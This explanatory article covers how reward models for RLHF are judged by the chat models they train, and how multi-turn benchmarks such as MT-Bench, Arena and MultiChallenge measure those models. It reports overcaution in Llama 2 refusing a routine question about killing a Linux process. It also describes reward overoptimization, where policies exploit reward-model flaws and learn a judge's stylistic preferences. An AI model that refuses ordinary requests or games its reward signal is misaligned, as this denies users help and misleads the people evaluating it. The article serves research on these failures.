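# Evaluating reward models through the performance of the chat models they train

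## What is a reward model, and why judge it by the chat model it trains?

A reward model is a program that takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a score predicting how much people will like the reply. Most reward models are language models with a new final layer. Developers train chat assistants to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the first assistant trained this way that most people used.

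The purpose of the score is to help train a better chat model, so many researchers judge a reward model by the chat model it trains. In this approach, called downstream evaluation, they train a chat model with the reward model, test the chat model on a benchmark, and attribute the result to the reward model. Direct evaluation skips the training and checks whether the reward model's scores agree with comparisons of replies that people have already made.

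RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three kinds of training that turn a raw language model into a usable product. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, mostly shapes style and subtler preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reward models matter most where no such program exists, such as when judging whether a condolence letter is tactful.

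### From human comparisons to a chat model

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, continued a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

The standard remedy comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors, called labelers. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, labelers wrote example replies and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

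Next the team collected preferences by having labelers rank four to nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of one chosen and one rejected reply, so nine ranked replies yield 36 pairs. The team then took the fine-tuned model, removed the layer that predicts the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number that is higher for the chosen reply. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for a chat model of 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

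The last step was policy training. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model whose behaviour the training changes, here the chat model. The policy generated replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them in place of the labelers, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. No human looked at these replies during training, so any mistake in the reward model's scores could be trained into the chat model. Even so, labelers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

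### How comparisons become a score

Labelers say which reply is better, never by how much, and the reward model has to turn this into a number. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

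Training looks for scores that make the labelers' actual choices probable. For each pair it minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice the labeler made, which simplifies to

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Reply A lists the steps and reply B recommends a dry cleaner. The labeler chooses A, and the reward model currently gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The formula gives the labeler's choice a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the labeler had chosen B, that choice would have a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70. Training would then push the scores together about four and a half times as hard as it pushes them apart in the first case. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

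The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give exactly the same loss, so a score of 2.0 means nothing without the scores of other replies to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their reward model's scores before policy training so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. Accuracy, the most common direct measure of a reward model, is the share of pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score. It ignores the size of the difference, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

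### What the policy training maximizes

With nothing to hold it back, policy training would drive the chat model towards whatever text scores highest, including text that the reward model scores highly by mistake. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In Lambert's formulation, adapted slightly, the training looks for the policy π that maximizes

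average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is a reply that the policy generates for it, and π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before policy training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own replies. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the fixed copy to give a certain reply, the logarithm for that reply is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3, which lowers a score of 2.0 to about 1.7.

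Developers choose β, and a large value keeps the chat model close to where it began. Lowering β lets the chat model earn more reward, but it also picks up more of the reward model's errors. The same reward model can therefore produce noticeably different chat models at two settings of β, which makes it harder to judge the reward model by the chat model it trains.

The choice of training method also matters. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, works in rounds. In each round, the policy generates replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the scores. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO makes the words in better-than-expected replies more probable and the words in worse ones less probable. It also caps the benefit of changing any word's probability by more than a set proportion,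 often 20%, in one round, which keeps a few abnormal scores from ruining the policy. Because the policy generates new replies each round, the reward model keeps scoring text that its earlier scores helped produce, and late in training this text may look quite unlike anything the labelers compared.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids these rounds. For the policy that maximizes the objective above, β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) equals the reward, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry loss, so this expression can replace r in the loss, and the policy can be trained directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. To compare reward models using DPO, researchers use them to make the pairs. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled a set of replies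 to each prompt from the starting model, labelled the highest-scoring one as chosen, and drew the rejected one at random from the ranking. The reward model scores replies only before training starts, so the policy has less opportunity to drift toward replies that the reward model scores wrongly.

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This requires no training. If a policy answers a certain question correctly 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts is correct is 94%. A perfect reward model would reach that figure, one that scored at random would stay at 30%, and one that gave high scores to confident errors could do worse than 30%. A larger N helps only up to a point, because more attempts also make it more likely that one of them exploits a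 flaw in the reward model, as Frick and colleagues observe. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring replies, a technique called rejection sampling.

### Why researchers look past the reward model

The simplest argument for downstream evaluation is that a reward model is a means of training a chat model. Frick and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, describe the "ultimate test" this way: "Does the reward model lead to good post-RLHF language model performance?" They argue that in principle nothing else matters, because the reward model exists only as a reference signal for training. A reward model that does well on test pairs has therefore still failed if the chat model it trains is poor.

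Another reason is that the most direct test was hard to interpret. Developers usually set aside some of their preference pairs and measured the reward model's accuracy on them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) put the agreement between people and reward models in the leading work of the time at roughly 60 to 75%, where guessing gives 50%. It is unclear how bad that is, because people also disagree with each other. The InstructGPT labelers agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons. If two labelers judge independently, that rate implies that even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match an individual labeler on at most about 84% of pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth, accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for the groups that had supplied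 the training data. Those accuracies look respectable if the best possible score is about 84% rather than 100%.

Nobody could compare these accuracy figures across laboratories either, because each came from a different set of prompts, replies and labelers. A reward model that scores 72% on easy pairs may be worse than one that scores 66% on hard pairs. Lambert and colleagues add that a single average hides disagreements among the labelers. If one group likes cautious answers and another likes blunt ones, readers cannot tell from the average which group's preference the reward model has learned.

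For years, there was hardly any shared public test for reward models. Lambert and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark for consistency, which checks whether a reward model's score stays the same when a reply is reworded without changing its meaning. The first general benchmark was RewardBench, released in 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory. AI2's *RewardBench* announcement describes testing over 30 reward models on prompts with one chosen and one rejected reply. Few reward models had been available to outsiders before then. Lambert called them "almost nonexistent in the open" in *Evaluations*, a post about the release in the Interconnects newsletter.

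Benchmarks for chat models, meanwhile, were plentiful and cheap to run. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges a chat model's replies against those of a reference model, and one run cost 5 to 15 dollars according to the same post. A team that had already trained a chat model could score it in an afternoon and compare the result with other teams' scores. For the reward model used to train it, the team had only a percentage score on private data.

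This practice is convenient, but Lambert, Gilbert and Zick criticized it. They described the prevailing logic as one in which a reward model is "deemed good when it is good for the downstream task". Their objection was partly about accountability. Human values enter the system as numbers through the reward model, yet developers scrutinized the finished chat model and rarely released or examined the reward model. Outsiders can find weaknesses in a closed chat model by attacking it through its public interface, but they have no such access to a private reward model, which its owner may reuse to train the next chat model.

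The paper proposes testing reward models directly, on varied examples sorted by category, such as reasoning and factual accuracy, much as MT-Bench tests chat models on a set of multi-turn conversations. It also proposes comparing scores for harmful and neutral texts, and searching for strings of text that get absurdly high or low scores, since training might lead the chat model to the same strings. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that reward models that do well on such tests train better chat models. It also says that deciding in advance what a reward model should and should not encode may reduce performance in the short term.

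The other difficulty with the downstream test is that each candidate reward model needs its own training run, followed by an evaluation of the resulting chat model. Frick and colleagues call this "prohibitively expensive", and in their own study they could run the test on only nine reward models. A developer who wants to know whether a small change to the preference data helped must wait for the whole pipeline to finish. Because Frick and colleagues accept the downstream test as the standard of truth, they look for cheaper measurements that predict its outcome.

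### Three places where the chain can break

Downstream evaluation would be straightforward if a better reward model reliably produced a better policy, and a better policy reliably scored higher on benchmarks. *The Alignment Ceiling*, a 2023 position paper by Lambert and Calandra, argues that developers assume these connections without having shown them. It calls the problem "objective mismatch", a term from robotics and control. Engineers in those fields may train a model to predict how a machine moves, then use its predictions to choose actions. The most accurate model overall does not always lead to the best actions, because its errors may fall where the task requires the most precision. The reward model plays the same role in RLHF, but a good reply is much harder to define than a robot staying upright.

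Lambert and Calandra trace the mismatch to three links, one of which is between the reward model and policy training. Engineers tend to take a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving, and they spend computing time looking for stable runs in which it rises. But a reward model that makes high scores easy to reach may just be easy to exploit. The result is overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality of the replies stalls or falls. Lambert and Calandra consider this link the one that involves the most engineering and the one that engineering is most likely to fix.

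The reward model and the evaluation may also favor different responses. The reward model is trained to fit the choices of particular labelers on particular prompts, but the benchmark may measure something else, or the public may want something else. Lambert and Calandra ask why reward models fall 25 to 40 points short of perfect accuracy. Some of that gap must come from honest disagreement among people, and some may come from a systematic difference between what the labelers rewarded and what users need.

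They think the remaining link, between policy training and evaluation, contributes least to the mismatch but shows it most plainly. Plotting the reward and a benchmark score during training shows whether the two diverge. The mismatch also appears in finished products. For example, Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", a routine question about stopping a computer program, apparently because of the word "kill". The reward model may well have scored refusals of violent requests highly, as its makers intended, and the policy extended those refusals to requests unrelated to violence.

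A chat benchmark can catch failures that a rising reward curve conceals, but it doesn't show which part of the system caused them. A disappointing score might come from bad preference data, a β that was too small, or a benchmark that tests something the labelers never considered. Lambert and Calandra advise holding parts of the system fixed while studying another, which for reward models means keeping the evaluation the same throughout. By the same reasoning, the starting model and the training algorithm should stay the same too.

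### Starling-7B: a gain with several possible causes

The chat model Starling-7B shows how hard it is to follow that advice after the fact. Zhu, Frick and colleagues released it in November 2023 with an accompanying page, *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*. They started from an open chat model, Openchat 3.5, and trained a reward model on Nectar, a new dataset of replies ranked by OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than by people. They then tuned Openchat against this reward model with advantage-induced policy alignment, an algorithm related to PPO.

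| Benchmark | Openchat 3.5 (before) | Starling-7B (after) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (score out of 10, GPT-4 as judge) | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval (% of comparisons won) | 88.51 | 91.99 |
| MMLU (% correct, multiple-choice knowledge test) | 64.3 | 63.9 |

Zhu and colleagues reported that Starling-7B beat every other model at the time on MT-Bench except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They credited both the new dataset and the new pipeline for reward training and policy tuning. That is a fair and cautious reading, because it gives the reward model only part of the credit. Starling-7B's scores rose on both chat benchmarks and fell slightly on the knowledge test, much as one would expect from training that changes how a model answers more than what it knows.

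The comparison shows that this reward model was good enough to improve this chat model on these benchmarks. It doesn't show whether another reward model would have done better, because the release page reports no run with a different one. GPT-4 also both ranked the training data and graded MT-Bench, so part of the gain may come from the chat model learning to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-RM-34B*, the page for a larger reward model trained on the same data, warn that the larger model probably leans towards GPT-4's preferences, "including longer responses".

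*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) offers a rival explanation. The gains of open models trained on AI feedback might come from using a weaker model to write the replies for supervised fine-tuning and a stronger one to supply the preferences. Preference training would then look powerful because the supervised fine-tuning before it was poor, and better replies at that earlier stage might have brought much of the same improvement without any reward model. The paper also found that the gains did not carry over to every model and every evaluator. Whether this explanation accounts for Starling's 0.28 points is unknown. Testing it would require a version of Openchat fine-tuned on replies from GPT-4.

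Starling's successor allows a closer, though still imperfect, comparison of two reward models. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chat models, Zhu and colleagues measured 80.7% accuracy for the new, larger reward model and 76.2% for the original. The new one also ranked first on AI2's list when RewardBench appeared. In *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues reported an MT-Bench score of 8.12 for the chat model they trained with it, 0.03 above the first Starling. But they had also moved to a newer version of Openchat and switched the algorithm to PPO. The better reward model may have added almost nothing, or the other two changes may have offset a large gain from it.

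## What do multi-turn chat benchmarks measure?

Starling-7B gained 0.28 points on MT-Bench, and its successor scored another 0.03 higher. The significance of these gains depends on how MT-Bench is scored. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark because scores on the usual tests of the time, such as multiple-choice exams, did not reliably distinguish a chat assistant from the raw language model it was built on, even though people could easily tell them apart and strongly preferred the assistant.

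### How MT-Bench reaches its score

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. The chat model answers a first request and then a second one that builds on it. Zheng and colleagues wrote both requests in advance, so the second does not depend on the model's first answer.

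In one of the writing questions, the model first has to write an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, with cultural experiences and must-see attractions. In the second turn, it has to rewrite its "previous response" so that every sentence starts with the letter A. To do this well, the model has to understand that "previous response" means the blog post, keep the content, and follow an awkward rule in every sentence.

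GPT-4 then grades the two replies separately. Its instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. For the second reply, its prompt includes the whole conversation. Suppose it gives the blog post a 9 and the rewrite a 5, because several of the rewrite's sentences start with other letters. The final score is the plain average of all 160 grades in the test, including these two.

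One extra point on one reply therefore raises the final score by 1/160, or about 0.006. Starling's gain of 0.28 equals about 45 extra points across the 160 replies. Its successor's further gain of 0.03 equals about five, which could result from GPT-4 scoring five replies one point higher.

The follow-ups test quite different abilities. One mathematics question defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then asks for an x that makes f(x) equal zero. Since f(2) is zero, a model that answers the first part correctly can reuse that result for the second, while a model that gets it wrong has to solve a cubic equation. Another question asks how economic indicators such as inflation and unemployment relate to each other, then asks for the same explanation "like I'm five". That follow-up mostly tests whether the model can change its tone. Half of the 160 grades are for first replies, which involve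 no earlier conversation.

The average combines all of this into one number. A gain of 0.28 could come from slightly better replies everywhere, or from a rise of about 2.2 points in one category and no change in the other seven. A model's performance can vary widely between categories. In comparisons with other models, the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an early open chat model, won 47.5% of the time on humanities questions and 18.0% on mathematics. Two reward models could therefore train chat models with the same average score, one better at writing and the other at programming, and only the category scores would show the difference.

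Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench is limited by combining accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure. They also say that it emphasizes helpfulness and largely neglects safety, although honesty and harmlessness are crucial in a chat assistant. A reward model that taught a policy to help with dangerous requests might not lower the policy's MT-Bench score. The score also depends on GPT-4's judgments, which agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other but had biases.

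### Three points gained without a reward model

Zheng and colleagues also showed experimentally how far an MT-Bench score can rise without a reward model. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta with no chat training, on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and shared online. This produced the Vicuna family of chat models. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

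| Model | Fine-tuning data | MMLU (% correct) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | about 3,000 conversations, 4.8 million tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B (first turns only) | 184 million tokens | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B (all) | 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-13B (all) | 370 million tokens | 52.1 | 6.39 |

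Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations more than doubled its MT-Bench score but raised its score on the MMLU knowledge test by only 2.1 points. Training on the full dataset, which had 77 times as much text, added another 9.8 points on MMLU and almost nothing on MT-Bench. LLaMA-13B scored higher on MMLU than the Vicuna model trained on 3,000 conversations, but less than half as high on MT-Bench, because it had not learned to answer like an assistant. When Zheng and colleagues asked it for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, it listed an increase in the money supply three times in slightly different words.

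Much of the gain probably came from style. GPT-4 wrote the replies in the 3,000 selected conversations and also graded the test. Zheng and colleagues describe what the model learned as "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)". Length may have contributed too. Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers trained from the same LLaMA model on a similar amount of text, scored 4.54. The replies in its training data averaged 65 tokens, compared with 343 in the selected conversations. But the two datasets also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much length alone contributed.

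A large gain on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence for a reward model unless the chat model could already hold a conversation before training. If a team trained a raw language model with a reward model and gained three points, a few thousand example conversations might have produced the same gain. Starling's much smaller gain is more informative about its reward model, because Starling started from Openchat, which was already a capable assistant and presumably had the easy improvements. Even so, a higher MT-Bench score with a flat MMLU score does not show a general increase in ability.

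The table also gives reason to doubt how much MT-Bench tests conversation. The Vicuna trained only on the first turn of each conversation scored 6.04, slightly more than the one trained on whole conversations. The difference is about six points in total over 160 replies, too small to mean much. But if the second turn demanded much conversational skill, we would expect training on later turns to help at least a little. Perhaps a single follow-up is too easy for that training to make a difference, or perhaps the base model had already learned what it needed from ordinary text.

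### Little room left at the top

GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. Even a perfect score would have beaten GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. Leading models have since passed 9, according to *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark. At that level most replies already earn a 9 or a 10, which leaves little room for better replies to score higher. Two reward models of quite different quality could therefore train chat models that both score about 9.2.

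MT-Bench can still separate small research models, which have room to improve their scores. Vicuna-13B, for example, scored 6.39 and the first Starling 8.09. Recent work on leading models uses the benchmark more as a point of reference or a source of examples. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, describes it as one of the first benchmarks of its kind and bases its own grouping of tasks on MT-Bench's categories. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it while building a test for judge models. They listed ways assistants fail in long conversations, such as contradicting themselves or forgetting an instruction, and checked the list against samples from MT-Bench and a larger successor, MT-Bench-101.

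### Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses visitors' prompts and votes instead of fixed questions and a judge model. A visitor to the website types any prompt, and two anonymous chat models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast while the names are visible do not affect the rankings.

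The ratings come from the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, but they score each chat model instead of each reply. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 70% against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and about 2.3 to 1. Under this formula the odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 3.5 to 1, or 78% of the time, even if no votes compare them directly. Arena then rescales the scores to resemble chess ratings, a change it describes as "purely cosmetic", to produce the Arena Score. The formula can also include features of a reply's style, such as length, so that a model doesn't rise in the rankings just by writing longer answers.

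An Arena Score predicts how often a model would win against the others, so a model could score highly simply because its rivals are poor. But a relative score has an advantage when people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. A team that tests one chat model in spring and another in autumn can therefore compare how often each beats the same unchanged rival, but it should be wary of comparing how many users found each one acceptable.

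Arena's conversations are also short, even though people can chat for as long as they like. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes by January 2024, on conversations that averaged 1.3 turns. Since every conversation has at least one turn, no more than about 30% can have had a second. The Arena Scores of that period therefore mostly reflected how well models answered a single message.

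Companies can also choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on the site. Arena openly lets companies test unreleased models under codenames, and it publishes a model's score on the leaderboard only if the company releases the model and the model meets Arena's requirements. If a company tests ten equally good variants and releases the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck. That luck would also inflate the evaluation of a reward model that helped train the released variant.

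For most research teams, however, the main obstacle is collecting enough votes. By January 2024, models on the site had received about 8,000 votes each on average. A team comparing ten reward models would need a large number of visitors to vote on ten chat models, one trained with each reward model. This is one reason to use automatic benchmarks instead.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have only one turn

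The automatic benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard often appear next to MT-Bench in tables of results, but neither tests multi-turn conversation. AlpacaEval's score is the percentage of its 805 instructions on which the judge model prefers the chat model's answer to a reference model's. Starling's gain on it was equivalent to about 28 more wins. A later version of AlpacaEval adjusts the percentage for length, because judge models tend to favor longer answers.

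Arena-Hard comes from the group behind Chatbot Arena. The original version has 500 demanding prompts that visitors typed into that site, and a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed version of GPT-4. The prompts are closer than MT-Bench's to what people actually ask, and there are more of them, so a few odd verdicts affect the score less.

Both benchmarks have a ceiling, but it is easier to raise than the one in MT-Bench. When most models win over 90% of their comparisons, the organizers can lower the win rates by switching to a stronger reference model, but the new scores can't then be compared with the old ones.

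Neither benchmark includes a follow-up request, so a reward model could teach a policy to ignore everything before the latest message without lowering the policy's scores. Good results on both show that a reward model helps with single answers, but not whether it also helps in the tenth message of a long conversation.

### MultiChallenge: using what came earlier

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the data company Scale AI, tests this more directly. It contains 273 conversations that average five turns and never exceed ten. The chat model reads each conversation and writes only the last reply. The tasks fall into four categories.

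In instruction retention, the user sets a rule at the start and expects the model to follow it throughout. For example, a user planning a children's film festival rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, then asks for historical films several messages later. In inference memory, the model has to recall a detail without a reminder. For example, a man looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes.

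Versioned editing tests whether the model can find and edit the right version of a document that has changed several times. For example, the user may ask to go back to the plan as it was before a workshop's finishing time moved. Self-coherence tests whether the model sticks to what it said earlier. In one conversation, the assistant explains that the user must register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user then says it is connected and asks the assistant to confirm that all that's left is to choose a book. The assistant should say no, because the user still has to register the e-reader.

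A person wrote a yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. A judge model can answer it by reading only the final reply, which is much easier than grading the whole exchange. The overall score is the average of the four category scores. Because the categories differ in size, each versioned editing conversation contributes about 0.6 points to the total, and each inference memory conversation about 0.2.

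In the original human evaluation, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%, and GPT-4o scored 12.5%. The scores were low partly because the benchmark deliberately includes only conversations on which at least three of six leading models had failed, which put those six at a disadvantage.

Scores have since roughly doubled. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* listed these as the top three in autumn 2026:

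| Model | MultiChallenge score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 81.95 ± 4.16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 78.70 ± 5.30 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 75.52 ± 4.05 |

Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* sets a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. No model's margin lies entirely above that of any of these three, so they share first place. The new scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2025, because in February 2026 Scale Labs changed the judge model and revised 54 of the tasks, about a fifth of the total.

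In March 2026, when the leading models were bunched at around 65%, *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) raised the possibility that 66% was a soft ceiling for current methods, but models have since passed it. The paper's results by category may hold up longer. Versioned editing was the hardest category, with an average of about 38.5% across models and a best score of 57.5%. On inference memory, the leading model reached almost 82%. Versioned editing therefore probably leaves the most room to show whether a new reward model helps with long conversations. But the category has only 41 conversations, so each one is worth 2.4 percentage points of the category score.

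### ComplexIF: following several rules at once

Newer benchmarks are designed to show what makes a long conversation difficult. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user adds requirements as the conversation proceeds. The model writes the final reply and passes only if that reply meets every requirement.

The benchmark has two parts. One contains 1,245 tasks with one to three strict rules about form, such as placing a keyword at an exact position in the text, and a program checks the result. The other contains 1,471 tasks with looser requirements, such as staying in character as a tour guide, and judge models do most of the scoring.

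Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the first part, with 48.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the second, with 76.5%. Both are older than the leaders on MultiChallenge, so the newest models may well do better.

Conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten turns, but the number of rules did. On the strictly checked tasks, the average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Each added rule was another chance to fail, though individual rules did not become harder to follow. The same effect appears with the looser requirements. Models met 90.6% of them, but if failures were independent, a reply with seven such requirements would meet all seven only about half the time.

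A chat model's settings can also change its score considerably. Allowing Qwen3.5 27B, an open model from Alibaba, to reason before answering raised its pass rate on the strict tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%. If one research team lets its chat model reason and another does not, this could easily affect their scores more than any difference between their reward models.

### Separating conversation from general ability

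A high score on any of these benchmarks may reflect a chat model's general ability rather than its skill in conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) offers a way to separate the two. It gives a model a task spread over a conversation and the same task in a single message, and a judge compares the two replies. If the reply from the conversation wins less than half the time, the model does worse in conversation than its general ability would suggest. This check is useful for evaluating a reward model because the chat model trained with it could improve on MT-Bench just by writing better single answers.

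Another gap is length, since conversations of two or even ten turns are short compared with a long working session. *Hy-MultiTurn* has longer dialogues, in Chinese, of 12 to 76 turns, which include distracting material and instructions that change along the way.

But the user's messages in all these conversations are written in advance. Li and colleagues call such tests static, as opposed to interactive tests, in which the user's messages depend on the model's replies. MT-Bench is static, although the model sees its own first answer when it writes the second. In MultiChallenge and ComplexIF, even the assistant's earlier replies were written in advance. A person planning a blog post about Hawaii might be glad if the assistant first asked which islands they had visited. In MT-Bench, that question would go unanswered, because the next message tells the model to rewrite its previous response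 with every sentence starting with A.

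## Does a multi-turn score test what the reward model was trained to judge?

The second user message in MT-Bench is fixed, so if the model's first reply is a clarifying question, it goes unanswered. RLHF training has a similar limitation because the reward model scores each reply before the user has responded to it.

Lambert and Calandra describe this set-up as a contextual bandit, a problem in which an agent sees some context, takes one action and receives a reward, which ends the round. In RLHF, the context is the conversation so far and the action is the whole reply, which the reward model scores once. The prompt x in the training objective can contain earlier messages, but the objective does not include the user's next message.

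In a real conversation, each reply affects what the user says next and what the model later reads. A policy can therefore earn a high reward for every reply and still serve the user badly.

### When a guess scores higher than a question

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user, played by a language model, asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a language-processing library. One model writes the function immediately, but its code also removes punctuation and common words such as "the", which the user never requested. The user later corrects the model's assumptions, but its final code is still wrong. Another model first asks how the user wants the text split and how to handle errors, and its final code passes every test.

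Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies in several ways. A language model rating helpfulness rated the guess higher because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero for correct code, because the guess was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the guess when the score also covered simulated later turns, especially when it covered two or three.

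A hypothetical example shows why the two kinds of score disagree. Suppose a guess is right 30% of the time and the user gets half of the wrong guesses fixed, so 65% of conversations succeed. Suppose also that a model that asks a clarifying question succeeds 90% of the time once it has the answer. Guessing scores higher on immediate success, by 30% to zero, because a question never completes the task by itself, but asking scores higher on the success of the conversation, by 90% to 65%. Even a reward model that predicted immediate success perfectly would therefore train the policy to guess.

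But guessing is sometimes better than asking. If each extra exchange reduces the value to the user by 0.1 points, the question is worth 0.80 and the guess 0.58, but a guess that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.94. With these numbers, the model should ask only when its guess has less than a two-thirds chance of being right.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models struggle when a user reveals a task gradually. The study split tasks from existing single-message tests into pieces. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages. The correct answer is five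 hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three, and that wrong answer stays in the conversation.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, and the model received credit for its best attempt. The team tested 15 models on 600 tasks, ten times each. As a control, they also put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. These are the average scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

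| Task | Original message | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, presenting the pieces in a bulleted list preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so cutting up the tasks lost little information. Spreading the pieces over several messages reduced performance by 39%.

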